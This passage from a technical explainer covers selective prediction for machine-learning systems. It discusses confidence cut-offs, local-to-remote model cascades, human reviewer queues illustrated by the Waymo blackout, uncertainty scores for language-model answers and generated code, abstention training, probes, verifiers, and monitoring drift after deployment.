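2. The local model makes a prediction. If its confidence is above the first cut-off, the system uses it.
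3. Otherwise, the device sends the full input to the remote model.
4. If the remote model's confidence is above the second cut-off, the system uses the remote prediction. Otherwise, it starts the fallback.

Weiss and Tonella illustrate this with a wildlife camera that takes a picture every 15 seconds. Most pictures show no animal, and the local model can recognize these on its own. In fog, it might misclassify a deer as a beaver, but with low confidence, so the camera sends the picture to the remote model, which recognizes the deer. If mud covers the lens, neither model is confident and the park's staff receive a warning.

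The first cut-off determines how many requests the system pays for, and the second determines how many inputs reach the fallback. Weiss and Tonella tested the first cut-off on its own in four tasks. One was to sort GitHub issues, which are reports on software projects, into bugs, feature requests and questions. Another, SQuADv2, was to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, including some questions whose answers are not in the text.

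| Task | Parameters, local / remote | Accuracy, local alone | Accuracy, remote alone | Share of inputs sent for about the remote model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews | 79,000 / 13 billion | 79.4% | 89.5% | 55% |
| GitHub issues | 223,000 / 125 million | 71.1% | 82.3% | 60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 2.9 million / 119 million | 67.8% | 85.2% | 60% |
| SQuADv2, all questions | 6 million / 175 billion | 28.0% | 30.8% | about 50% |

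With half the inputs sent and the second cut-off set to allow 1% false alarms, the system accepted 98% of both GitHub issues and ImageNet photographs. It was right on 82% of the accepted issues and 85% of the accepted photographs. Judging by these figures, halving the requests lowered accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

On the SQuADv2 questions that have an answer, the combined system answered 72.2% correctly when it sent 59% of the questions to the remote model, compared with 69.5% for the remote model alone. The local model was confident and correct on some questions that the remote model got wrong, so sending everything to the larger remote model would have cost more and produced more errors.

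The builder has to choose the two cut-offs together. When Weiss and Tonella included the unanswerable questions and set the second cut-off to a 10% false-alarm budget, only 34% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 39% for the local model with its own supervisor, which accepted fewer answers. Weiss and Tonella suspect that the second cut-off used up the budget by rejecting correct remote answers, while wrong answers that the local model had returned confidently never reached the second supervisor. A stricter second cut-off can't remove those errors, so the builder should try different pairs of cut-offs and compare their total costs.

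Sending inputs to the remote model also adds time. If the local step takes *t*₁ seconds, the remote step takes *t*₂, and the system sends a share *s* of inputs to the remote model, the average time per input is *t*₁ + *s* × *t*₂. For ImageNet, Weiss and Tonella measured 0.02 and 0.68 seconds, so if the system sends half the photographs, the average is 0.36 seconds per photograph. But each photograph it sends takes 0.70 seconds, slightly longer than if the device had sent it at once, and a system with a deadline has to allow for that longer time.

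The first supervisor also sends ambiguous inputs to the remote model, which may be no better at resolving them. Jitkrittum and colleagues found the same weakness with noisy labels. Weiss and Tonella suggest sending only inputs that are unfamiliar to the local model, but they did not test this.

More recent language models can choose whether to pass a question to a fallback before they attempt an answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, to make this choice for mathematics problems. The fallback was a model with 235 billion parameters, which solved 86% of the problems. Alone, the small models solved 60% and 69%. When they chose which problems to pass on, accuracy rose to 73% and 80%. Passing on the same number of problems at random gave 65% and 72%, so much of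 the improvement came from choosing the right problems and not just from using a better model.

### Human reviewers

A person is often the last fallback. In BiSupervised's GitHub task, for example, a maintainer would sort the issues that both supervisors reject. The builder can treat a reviewer like a second model, with a cost per case and an error rate on rejected inputs. But a reviewer can handle only so many cases an hour, and once a queue forms, each further rejection also adds delay.

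Suppose a clinic's system receives 100 images an hour and rejects 12 of them, and a doctor can review 15 an hour, so there is normally no backlog. If a faulty scanner then raises rejections to 25 an hour, the queue grows by 10 an hour. After six hours, 60 images are waiting, and the next one rejected will wait four hours. The clinic could not have predicted this from the average number of rejections on the validation set. Hendrickx and colleagues note that research usually assumes a constant rejection cost, although in reality it may vary.

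Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but a sudden rise in requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had set up the confirmation process in the early days of its service, and by the time of the outage it had over 2,500 cars.

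At a later hearing, Waymo said that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, and that the system had been overwhelmed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also mentions 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Too few staff may not have been the only cause. CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed and cars lost contact with the company, and a human fallback depends on that connection as much as on the reviewers.

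The delays also affected other people. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text message in which the mayor said that one stopped car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. One car waiting a minute for an answer causes little disruption, but dozens waiting at once can block a city's streets. The harm from a rejection therefore depends on how many others happen at the same time, which Chow's rule leaves out.

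If reviewers are the bottleneck, the builder can fix the share of inputs they receive. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this approach for cases where nobody can put a precise cost on a rejection. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, every limit on the share of inputs passed on corresponds to some value of the rejection cost *c*. During a surge, the system can raise *c* and send only the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores, but it will then accept more errors. Where those errors would be dangerous, the system needs another fallback that works without staff or a network, such as pulling over at the roadside.

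Reviewers can also save time by handling related requests together. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to move particular cars first. Prioritising them is difficult if the system treats each car's request as independent. In the wildlife camera example, an administrator who gets several warnings in a short time sends someone to clean the lens, which resolves them all.

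In response to the outage, Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. This in effect loosens the cut-off during power cuts. The 7,000 successful crossings are evidence that this may be safe, but they are weaker evidence if staff confirmed many of them.

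## Applying the rule to language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The supervisor has to decide about the whole answer, so it can't use these probabilities directly as an uncertainty score, as it can with an image classifier.

The probability a model gives to the wording of an answer can differ a great deal from the probability that the answer is correct. A model that always gives Canberra as the capital of Australia may divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so that each wording looks unlikely. A model can also give a false answer a high probability, because it learns common mistakes along with facts when it is trained to predict text. Some companies that host models return only the text,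 so the builder has no token probabilities to use.

### Scores for text

The simplest score is *sequence likelihood*, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Long answers have low products whether or not they are right, so papers usually average the logarithms instead. For an answer of *n* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i* given the question and the earlier tokens:

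**confidence = (1/*n*) × Σ ln *pᵢ***

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the average of their natural logarithms is −0.34. When a model reasons before it answers, *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens of the final answer only.

Other scores compare several answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. It gives "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" three times. *Agreement* is the share of samples that mean the same as the answer the system would use, here 7 out of 10. It works like the variation ratio, with sampled answers in place of networks.

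*Semantic entropy* is entropy over meanings instead of classes. It replaces the softmax numbers with the share of samples that have each meaning. The shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.61 nats. Entropy over the four wordings would be 1.28 nats, although most of that variation is harmless. To group the answers by meaning, the supervisor uses another language model to check whether two answers imply each other. Ten different answers form 45 pairs, and each pair can need a check in both directions, so this can take 90 checks.

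A builder can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any hosted model, but if the model only answers 90 or 95, the only useful cut-off is between them. A score called P(True) avoids this problem. The builder shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and divides the probability of the reply "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

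| Score | Extra generation per question | Token probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | None | Yes |
| Confidence stated in words | A few tokens | No |
| P(True) | No new answer, but one more pass to read the old one | Yes |
| Agreement | Typically 5 to 10 more answers | No |
| Semantic entropy | Typically 5 to 10 more answers, plus the comparisons | No, if it counts samples |

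### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy is 0 whether all ten samples say "Sydney" or all ten say "Canberra". In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) examined how much such consistently repeated errors matter when a system may make only a few errors. They tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ and open-ended medical exam questions. Each collection had 1,000 questions, and they drew ten samples per question to compute semantic entropy.

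With Qwen3 4B, many TriviaQA questions had a semantic entropy near 0, and the model answered some of them correctly and others incorrectly. A cut-off can't separate answers with the same score, so ties limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose all ten samples agree on 400 of 1,000 questions, and 48 of those answers are wrong. The strictest cut-off that accepts any answers then accepts all 400, with an error rate of 12%, so a builder who needs 5% has to reject everything. On BioASQ, no entropy-based score got the error rate of Ministral 8B down to 15% unless the system rejected nearly all its answers.

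Phillips and colleagues propose as a remedy a *correctness probe*, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the answer will be right. They trained one on 700 questions per collection, using the activations just before the model begins its answer, and used logistic regression to combine the probe's output with each entropy score. The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on TriviaQA.

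| Model | Accuracy | Sequence likelihood | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe and semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 72% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Adding the probe to sequence likelihood raised its AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. The evidence that the probe helps semantic entropy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Semantic entropy alone had the higher AUROC in 7 of the 12 combinations, and also came closer to the target error rate in 7. The logistic regression may have relied too much on the probe because both were trained on the same questions, and the probe looks better on those questions than it is. Fitting the regression on separate questions would avoid this.

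AUROC can also miss an improvement that matters for a strict target. With Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe worsened AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79 but improved the average error rate over all acceptance rates. AUROC counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, but the error rate at a strict cut-off depends only on how well the score ranks the most certain answers. A builder with a low error target should therefore compare scores at the acceptance rates they expect to use.

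None of the scores made the models reliable on the medical exam questions, of which they answered at most 23% correctly. Phillips and colleagues set cut-offs for error rates between 5% and 30%, but the actual rates differed from these targets by 20 percentage points on average in the best case. The way they chose cut-offs probably widened the gap, because they took the loosest one that met the target on 150 questions, without the margin for chance that the exact binomial bound would add.

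### Scores for generated code

Token probabilities are a particularly poor guide to whether a program works. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) describe a task that requires comparing every pair of numbers in a list. The model generated a program that does this and one that compares only neighbouring numbers, with similar confidence in each.

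One study computed 17 uncertainty scores for programs from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two collections of short programming tasks. The best score had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70 for each model and collection, but it was not always the same score. On one collection, accepting only the 10% of programs with the highest token confidence raised CodeLlama's accuracy from 46% to 66% but left OpenCoder's at 71%. On BigCodeBench, a harder collection of 1,140 tasks, CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the tasks. A random tenth of its programs would therefore contain about seven that work, but the tenth with the highest confidence contained none.

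Calibration did not help. On one of the collections of short tasks, it reduced the average squared difference between CodeLlama's token confidence and the outcome (1 if the program works, 0 if it doesn't) from 0.46 to 0.25. But giving every program the average success rate as its confidence would have done almost as well, and that can't help anyone choose between programs.

Unlike most text, however, a program can be run. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sample ten programs for each task, run them on the same ten inputs and group those that produce identical results. Their score also measures how far the groups differ. Let *p(g)* be the share of programs in group *g*, and *d(g)* the share of inputs on which that group's results differ from those of the first program, which is the one the system would use. Then:

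**uncertainty = Σ *p(g)* × *d(g)*, summed over the other groups**

If two programs both crash on an input, that input counts as a partial difference of 0.6 or 0.8, depending on whether the errors match.

In two of the tasks, the ten programs split into groups of eight and two, so semantic entropy is 0.50 nats for both. In the first task, the model's first program was in the larger group, and the other two programs differed from it on one input in ten. Its score was 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and it was correct. In the second task, the first program was in the smaller group, and the other eight differed from it on every input. Its score was 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and it was wrong. Unlike semantic entropy, the score depends on how often the programs disagree and on whether the chosen program is in the minority.

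On LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 competitive programming tasks, this score had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Semantic entropy, with a language model judging which programs were equivalent, had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69. Computing the new score took about 5.7 seconds per task, including 3 seconds to generate the programs. With three programs and three inputs, it took about 2 seconds, but AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.78.

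The researchers made the inputs by altering the collection's test inputs, which a builder may not have. Without those test inputs, AUROC for GPT-4o-mini was 0.79. On BigCodeBench, where one task can have several valid outputs, AUROC was 0.67 even after the researchers changed how they compared programs.

He and colleagues turned the score into an acceptance rule that needs no extra model, only labelled tasks for choosing the cut-off. They allowed the supervisor to accept at most 5% of the wrong programs. On new LiveCodeBench tasks, it accepted 6.4% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong programs, and 74.5% of its decisions to accept or reject were right.

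The paper doesn't give an acceptance rate, but it can be calculated from these figures and the model's 49% success rate. The supervisor must have accepted about 55% of the correct programs, or about 30% of all programs, and about 11% of the accepted ones were wrong. So the rule reduces the error rate from 51% to about 11%, but it rejects nearly half of the correct programs. Limiting the share of wrong programs accepted to 5% doesn't limit the error rate among accepted programs to 5%, and here that rate is about twice as high.

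*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeRefuser, a system that decides whether a model should attempt a task. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests, and CodeRefuser accepts the task if enough of the programs behave alike on the tests. Some tests are invalid, and correct programs can give different results on them. For example, if the task is to compute the *n*-th Fibonacci number and a test uses a negative *n*, one correct program may report an error and another may return 0. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests on which many programs crash or the results vary widely.

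A task counts as too hard if three randomly chosen programs would all be wrong with a probability above 20%. With *c* correct programs among *N*, this probability is:

**C(*N* − *c*, 3) / C(*N*, 3)**

If 20 of 64 programs are correct, the chance that three programs drawn from them are all wrong is 32%. If 30 are correct, it is 14%. The limit for accepting a task is about 42% correct programs, so the system can accept a task even when a single program is more likely to be wrong than right. A builder who will use only one program would replace the 3 in the formula with 1.

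Zhou and colleagues set the cut-offs with a statistical guarantee that limits the risk of accepted tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, a collection of nearly 1,000 simple Python tasks, CodeRefuser had to refuse about 30% of tasks to meet the limit. A cut-off on perplexity, which is based on sequence likelihood, had to refuse over 80%. Like the perplexity cut-off, CodeRefuser raised many false alarms, as only about half of the tasks it refused were too hard for the model.

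### Where to make the decision

All these scores are used outside the model to decide whether to accept an answer. A developer can instead train the model to decline to answer, or add a separate component that judges each answer. That component can be a probe or a *verifier*, a second model that reads the question and the answer.

| Method | What the builder needs | Added work per question | Adjusting the acceptance rate later |
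|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on the model's own score | Token probabilities or several samples | From nothing to about ten more answers | Change the cut-off |
| Training the model to decline | The model's weights, labelled questions and time to train | Little or none | Train again, with uncertain results |
| Probe | The model's activations and labelled answers | Almost none | Change the cut-off |
| Verifier | A second model that can judge the answers | A pass through the second model | Change the cut-off |

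### How often current models decline by themselves

Language models already decline some questions without a supervisor, and they differ greatly in how often. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

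| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly. On the other half, the first gives a wrong answer 59% of the time and the second 4% of the time, and both otherwise decline to answer. Wrong answers then make up 37% of the answers the first model gives and 4% of those the second gives, so the first needs a supervisor much more urgently.

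The rate does not count false alarms, though. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, and so would one that declined half the questions it could have answered. The builder also has little control over the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon is more capable than its predecessor Argon but guesses almost three times as often, so a system that relied on Argon to decline questions would behave differently after the update.

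### Training a model to decline

Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods against a cut-off, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three collections of factual questions. R-Tuning teaches a model to add whether it is sure of its answer. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. UCPO rewards the same three outcomes but adjusts the weight of declining during training.

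A model that declines more questions usually makes fewer errors, even if it chooses them badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore set each cut-off so that the supervised model answered the same share of questions as the trained one. They then split the remaining difference into two parts. Let *e*₀ be the starting model's error rate and *b* the acceptance rate. Let *D* be the share of declined questions that the starting model had answered wrongly, and let *G* be the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it spoiled, divided by the number of accepted answers. Then:

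**error rate among accepted answers = *e*₀/*b* − *D* × (1 − *b*)/*b* − *G***

A cut-off doesn't change any answers, so *G* is 0 and only *D* can lower the error rate. If the starting model is wrong on 40% of questions and the system accepts 70%, a *D* of 84% gives an error rate of 21%. If training also raises *G* to 5 percentage points, the error rate falls to 16%.

These values are close to what the researchers measured. *D* averaged 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for a cut-off on semantic entropy and 59.5% for a cut-off on sequence likelihood, so TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from having learned to answer better (*G* was 5.1 points).

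This suggests training the model only to answer correctly and using a cut-off to decide which answers to accept. Zhang and colleagues call this combination TAPS. The table gives average error rates in percent. Within each row, all methods accepted the same share of answers.

| Trained method | Trained to decline | Untrained, semantic entropy | Untrained, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
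|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a cut-off on the untrained model, so there is little reason to use them here. The results were closer for TruthRL. TAPS with a probe had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards. Its average lead of 1.5 points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse.

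The stronger argument for a cut-off is that it lets a builder control how often the model answers. With TruthRL's rewards, an answer that has probability *p* of being wrong earns 1 − 2*p* on average, so a model that maximized its reward would decline whenever declining earned more. By Chow's reasoning, a reward of 0.5 for declining should produce a cut-off at a 25% probability of error, and a reward of −0.5 should produce one at 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining, its acceptance rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. A builder can still apply a cut-off to the answers of a model trained to decline, but this can only lower the acceptance rate further.

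Training Llama-3.1-8B for accuracy often made sequence likelihood, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted after the training lost little of this ability. Anyone who retrains a model should therefore compare the scores again as well as adjust the cut-off.

Training a model to decline can also damage its other abilities. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose, before answering, whether to pass a problem on, and compared how many problems the models could solve before and after training. Models fine-tuned on the right choice alone kept on average only 34% of their ability in mathematics (13% for Qwen3-4B) and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning, in which the models write out their reasons before choosing, preserved all of their ability.

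Training worked well for mathematics. Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the choices by the average of two F1 scores, one for solving a problem and one for passing it on. The trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five sampled answers, 0.75 for semantic entropy, and 0.51 for asking the untrained model whether it could solve the problem. The trained model needed only about 151 tokens to choose, whereas agreement and semantic entropy require five full solutions. If each solution is long and the builder can retrain the model, training it to choose first may save a lot of computation.

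### Probes on internal activations

A probe adds almost no computation per answer because the model has already computed the activations it reads. Its usefulness seems to depend on when it reads them. Phillips and colleagues' probe used the activations from before the first word of the answer, so the system can avoid generating an answer that is likely to be wrong. Averaged over the four models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.72 on BioASQ and 0.66 on the medical exam questions. It did better than sequence likelihood on all three collections but scored 0.03 to 0.04 below semantic entropy.

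Zhang and colleagues' probe used the activations at the end of the answer, so it also had information about what the model had written. They also had up to 8,000 labelled questions per probe, compared with 700 in the other study. Their probe matched semantic entropy on the untrained models when the system accepted the same share of answers as TruthRL, and led by 1.4 to 3 points on the models trained for accuracy. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the later activations or the additional labelled questions matter more, but a builder who has to generate the answer anyway can easily try the later activations.

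Yang and colleagues found that training did better than a probe on mathematics problems. A probe that read only the question scored 0.71 for Qwen3-4B on their measure, while the model trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.85 over three training runs. It may be hard to tell from the question alone whether a model can solve a long problem. A probe that reads the finished solution would be a fairer comparison with a supervisor that checks answers.

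If labelled answers are scarce, the builder can train a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. The ten samples per question are then needed only during training, so the probe takes less compute to use than semantic entropy. In Phillips and colleagues' tests, such probes had an average AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. The probe will also tend to miss errors that every sample repeats, because those answers were labelled as certain in its training data.

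Rathnasuriya and Yang found that a model's internal activations differ between working and failing programs in ways that token confidence doesn't show. They describe this result as exploratory, but it suggests that probes could help with code too. Probes need access to activations, which companies that host models rarely give users.

### Verifiers

A verifier can work with a hosted model because it needs only the question and the answer. It is useful only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones, and just reading code seems to be a poor way to do this. Rathnasuriya and Yang had a language model estimate whether each program would pass its tests, without running it. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63 and was below 0.55 for six of the eight combinations of model and collection.

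In research, including the studies by Phillips and Zhang and their colleagues, language models often judge answers successfully when they are given the correct answer and only have to decide whether the two match. A verifier in a working system has no correct answer to compare with, so a judge's accuracy in such studies is weak evidence of how well it would supervise.

Running a program gives a verifier evidence that doesn't depend on how plausible the code looks. If the builder has reliable tests, they are better than any uncertainty score, because a failed test shows a definite error. Tests that the model writes itself are much weaker, and Zhou and colleagues got more use from them in measuring the model's uncertainty than in verifying its answers. They first considered a method that used the tests to estimate how often a model's programs were right, and refused the task if the estimate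 was too low. On HumanEval, a collection of 164 programming problems, only 24% of the tasks this method refused for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were too hard for the model. The share rose to 73% when the researchers instead used the tests to see which programs behaved alike, and discarded invalid programs.

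## Keeping the cut-off valid when inputs change

A cut-off works as intended only while new inputs resemble the validation set used to choose it. In use, cameras get dirty, customers ask about new products and software teams replace models. Weiss and Tonella measured the effect of such changes by setting a cut-off on ordinary images and applying it to artificially corrupted ones. The table gives their results for the largest softmax number.

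| Images | False-alarm budget | Acceptance rate, ordinary | Acceptance rate, corrupted | Supervised accuracy, ordinary | Supervised accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 98% | 82% | 97% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 88% | 49% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 95% | 79% | 77% | 61% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 79% | 54% | 84% | 75% |
| Traffic signs | 10% | 74% | 70% | 96% | 97% |
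| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 83% | 82% | 89% | 89% |

Without a supervisor, the digit classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 76% when the digits were corrupted. The 10% cut-off rejected most of the additional errors, but it sent more than half of the digits to the fallback. The figures imply that it rejected about 38% of the correct predictions, nearly four times the intended 10%. The 1% cut-off still accepted 82% of the corrupted digits, and 15% of those predictions were wrong.

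On ImageNet, the 10% cut-off rejected about half of the errors on ordinary photographs and nearly three quarters on corrupted ones. But the model made almost twice as many errors on the corrupted photographs, so the error rate among accepted predictions still rose from 16% to 25%. Corruption hardly affected the results on traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

An ensemble of 50 networks did not prevent the problem. With the average softmax number and a 10% budget, it accepted 46% of the corrupted digits with 96% accuracy, almost the same as a single network.

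### What a builder can see without labels

The system can count how many predictions it accepts, so a fall in acceptance from 88% to 49% shows up within a few dozen inputs. Detecting a fall in supervised accuracy from 97% to 85% requires someone to check the accepted predictions. The acceptance rate is therefore the easiest warning sign to monitor, and it is worth recording from the first day.

Small changes in the acceptance rate can be due to chance. If the true rate is 88%, the rate in a batch of 1,000 independent inputs will be between 86% and 90% about 95% of the time. Successive camera images are not independent, so for a car it is better to base the normal range on how much the rate varies between ordinary drives.

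Cut-offs can be very stable when the inputs stay the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tests language models that can abandon an answer partway through. The researchers set a cut-off for a chosen abstention rate on one half of the data and applied it to the other half, with 20 random splits for each training run. On average, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the chosen one. A lasting change of five or ten points in the abstention rate therefore deserves an explanation. This includes a fall, since a model that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will also abstain less.

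The acceptance rate only shows how many scores are on each side of the cut-off. Comparing the whole distribution of recent scores with that of the validation set can reveal a change earlier. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) compare the average entropy of recent predictions with that of a reference period, and do the same for the model's internal activations.

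The mix of predicted labels is also worth tracking. Let *o(c)* be the number of recent predictions of class *c*, and *e(c)* the number expected from the reference period. The χ² statistic measures the difference:

**χ² = Σ (*o(c)* − *e(c)*)² / *e(c)*, summed over all classes**

Suppose 10% of the signs a car reads are normally stop signs, but 40 of the latest 200 are. If we count all other signs as one class, χ² is 400/20 + 400/180, or about 22. With two classes, chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only 5% of the time.

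In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this test on language models that choose one option from a list. When they changed how common each right answer was, the test detected the change in 95% to 99% of cases, while tests on confidence and internal activations missed it. The models were no less accurate after the change, though, so such an alarm is a reason to check some labels rather than proof of a problem.

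None of these signals can replace labels. A network can treat unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones and give them high confidence scores. In the same study, a small 0.6-billion-parameter model sorted bank customers' questions and financial news into categories it had not been trained on. Even among the 5% of decisions with the highest confidence, 30% to 60% were wrong.

### Checking the accepted predictions

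If the fallback is a person, their review also produces labels for the rejected predictions. Nobody normally checks the accepted predictions, so the builder has to arrange for someone to label a random sample of them. Labels for accepted predictions show how many errors the supervisor misses, and labels for rejected ones show how many false alarms it raises. A builder who wants to loosen the cut-off also needs the labels for rejected predictions, because a looser cut-off would accept some of those predictions.

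The accepted predictions checked to estimate the error rate have to be a random sample. Checking only the least confident ones will overestimate the rate, and relying on customer complaints will miss every error that customers don't notice. Late labels can also bias the estimate. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which covers monitoring language models that look up documents, allows for late labels only if the delay is unrelated to whether the prediction was wrong. If reviewers take longer over disputed cases, the first labels to arrive will underestimate the error rate. Waiting until the whole sample has labels avoids this.

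Human reviewers can also become less accurate, for example when they are tired or the cases change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies models that decide when to ask an expert whose accuracy changes over time. For the cases it passes on, and only those, the model finds out whether the expert was right. This feedback raised accuracy slightly on average, even when it arrived only every ten steps or covered a quarter of the cases passed on. A builder can get similar information by asking a second person to review some of the rejected cases.

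Detecting a small increase in the error rate takes many labels. Suppose the error rate among accepted predictions was 1% at release and has risen to 2%. The builder checks a random sample of them and raises an alarm if the number of errors reaches a limit. The limit is chosen so that an unchanged system would trigger the alarm less than 5% of the time.

| Accepted predictions checked | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of noticing a rise to 2% |
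|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 14% |
| 500 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 29 | 97% |

It therefore takes about 1,000 labels to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% with reasonable certainty. If a clinic's system accepts 880 images a day and a doctor checks 50 of them, collecting the sample takes 20 days. In that time the system accepts 17,600 predictions and makes about 176 more errors than it would have at 1%. Larger increases can be detected much sooner. If the error rate jumps to 10%, a sample of 100 will almost certainly trigger the alarm.

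Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests of an unchanged system have a 64% chance of at least one. Sequential tests use wider margins to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a standard version by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which compares the error rate in use with the original one and allows for uncertainty in both. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also aims to detect only changes that make the model's performance much worse. This suits cases like the corrupted traffic signs, where the images changed but the accuracy did not.

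An error rate averaged over all the time since release is slow to reflect a recent change. After 10,000 accepted predictions with 1% errors, another 1,000 with 5% errors raise the average only to 1.4%. Lamaakal and colleagues therefore label a random sample from a window of recent inputs, calculate an upper bound on the window's error rate, and switch the system to its fallback if the bound exceeds the target. They report almost no violations of the target on tissue slides, images in different styles and artificial data.

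A window has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If it holds 1,000 predictions and the error rate rose from 1% to 11% for the last 100, the average over the window is only 2%. The upper bound also requires many labels. For a 1% target, it takes about 300 labelled predictions without a single error, and more if the bound has to stay valid over repeated checks. A system with a strict target and few labels would be in its fallback most of the time.

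### Resetting the cut-off after a change

After any change to the model, the builder should run the new version on the validation set and recalculate the cut-off. If the validation inputs are still representative, the existing labels can be reused, because the right answers have not changed. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* lists using a new model with the old model's cut-off as one of the steps that break its guarantee.

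A model can keep its accuracy while its scores change a great deal. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, trained five language models on one task after another. They used cut-offs to choose which labels to include in a set of possible answers, rather than to accept or reject single answers. The set was supposed to contain the right label 90% of the time. For Llama-3 8B, this share fell from 92% to 61% over five tasks in the worst case. Its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its starting value, because training had changed its top answers much less than its probabilities.

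One of their other examples is less convincing. After a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, was trained to recognize the sentiment of sentences, the share on an unrelated task fell from 87% to 34%, while accuracy changed by only two points. But that task has three possible answers and accuracy started at 30%, so there was little accuracy to lose.

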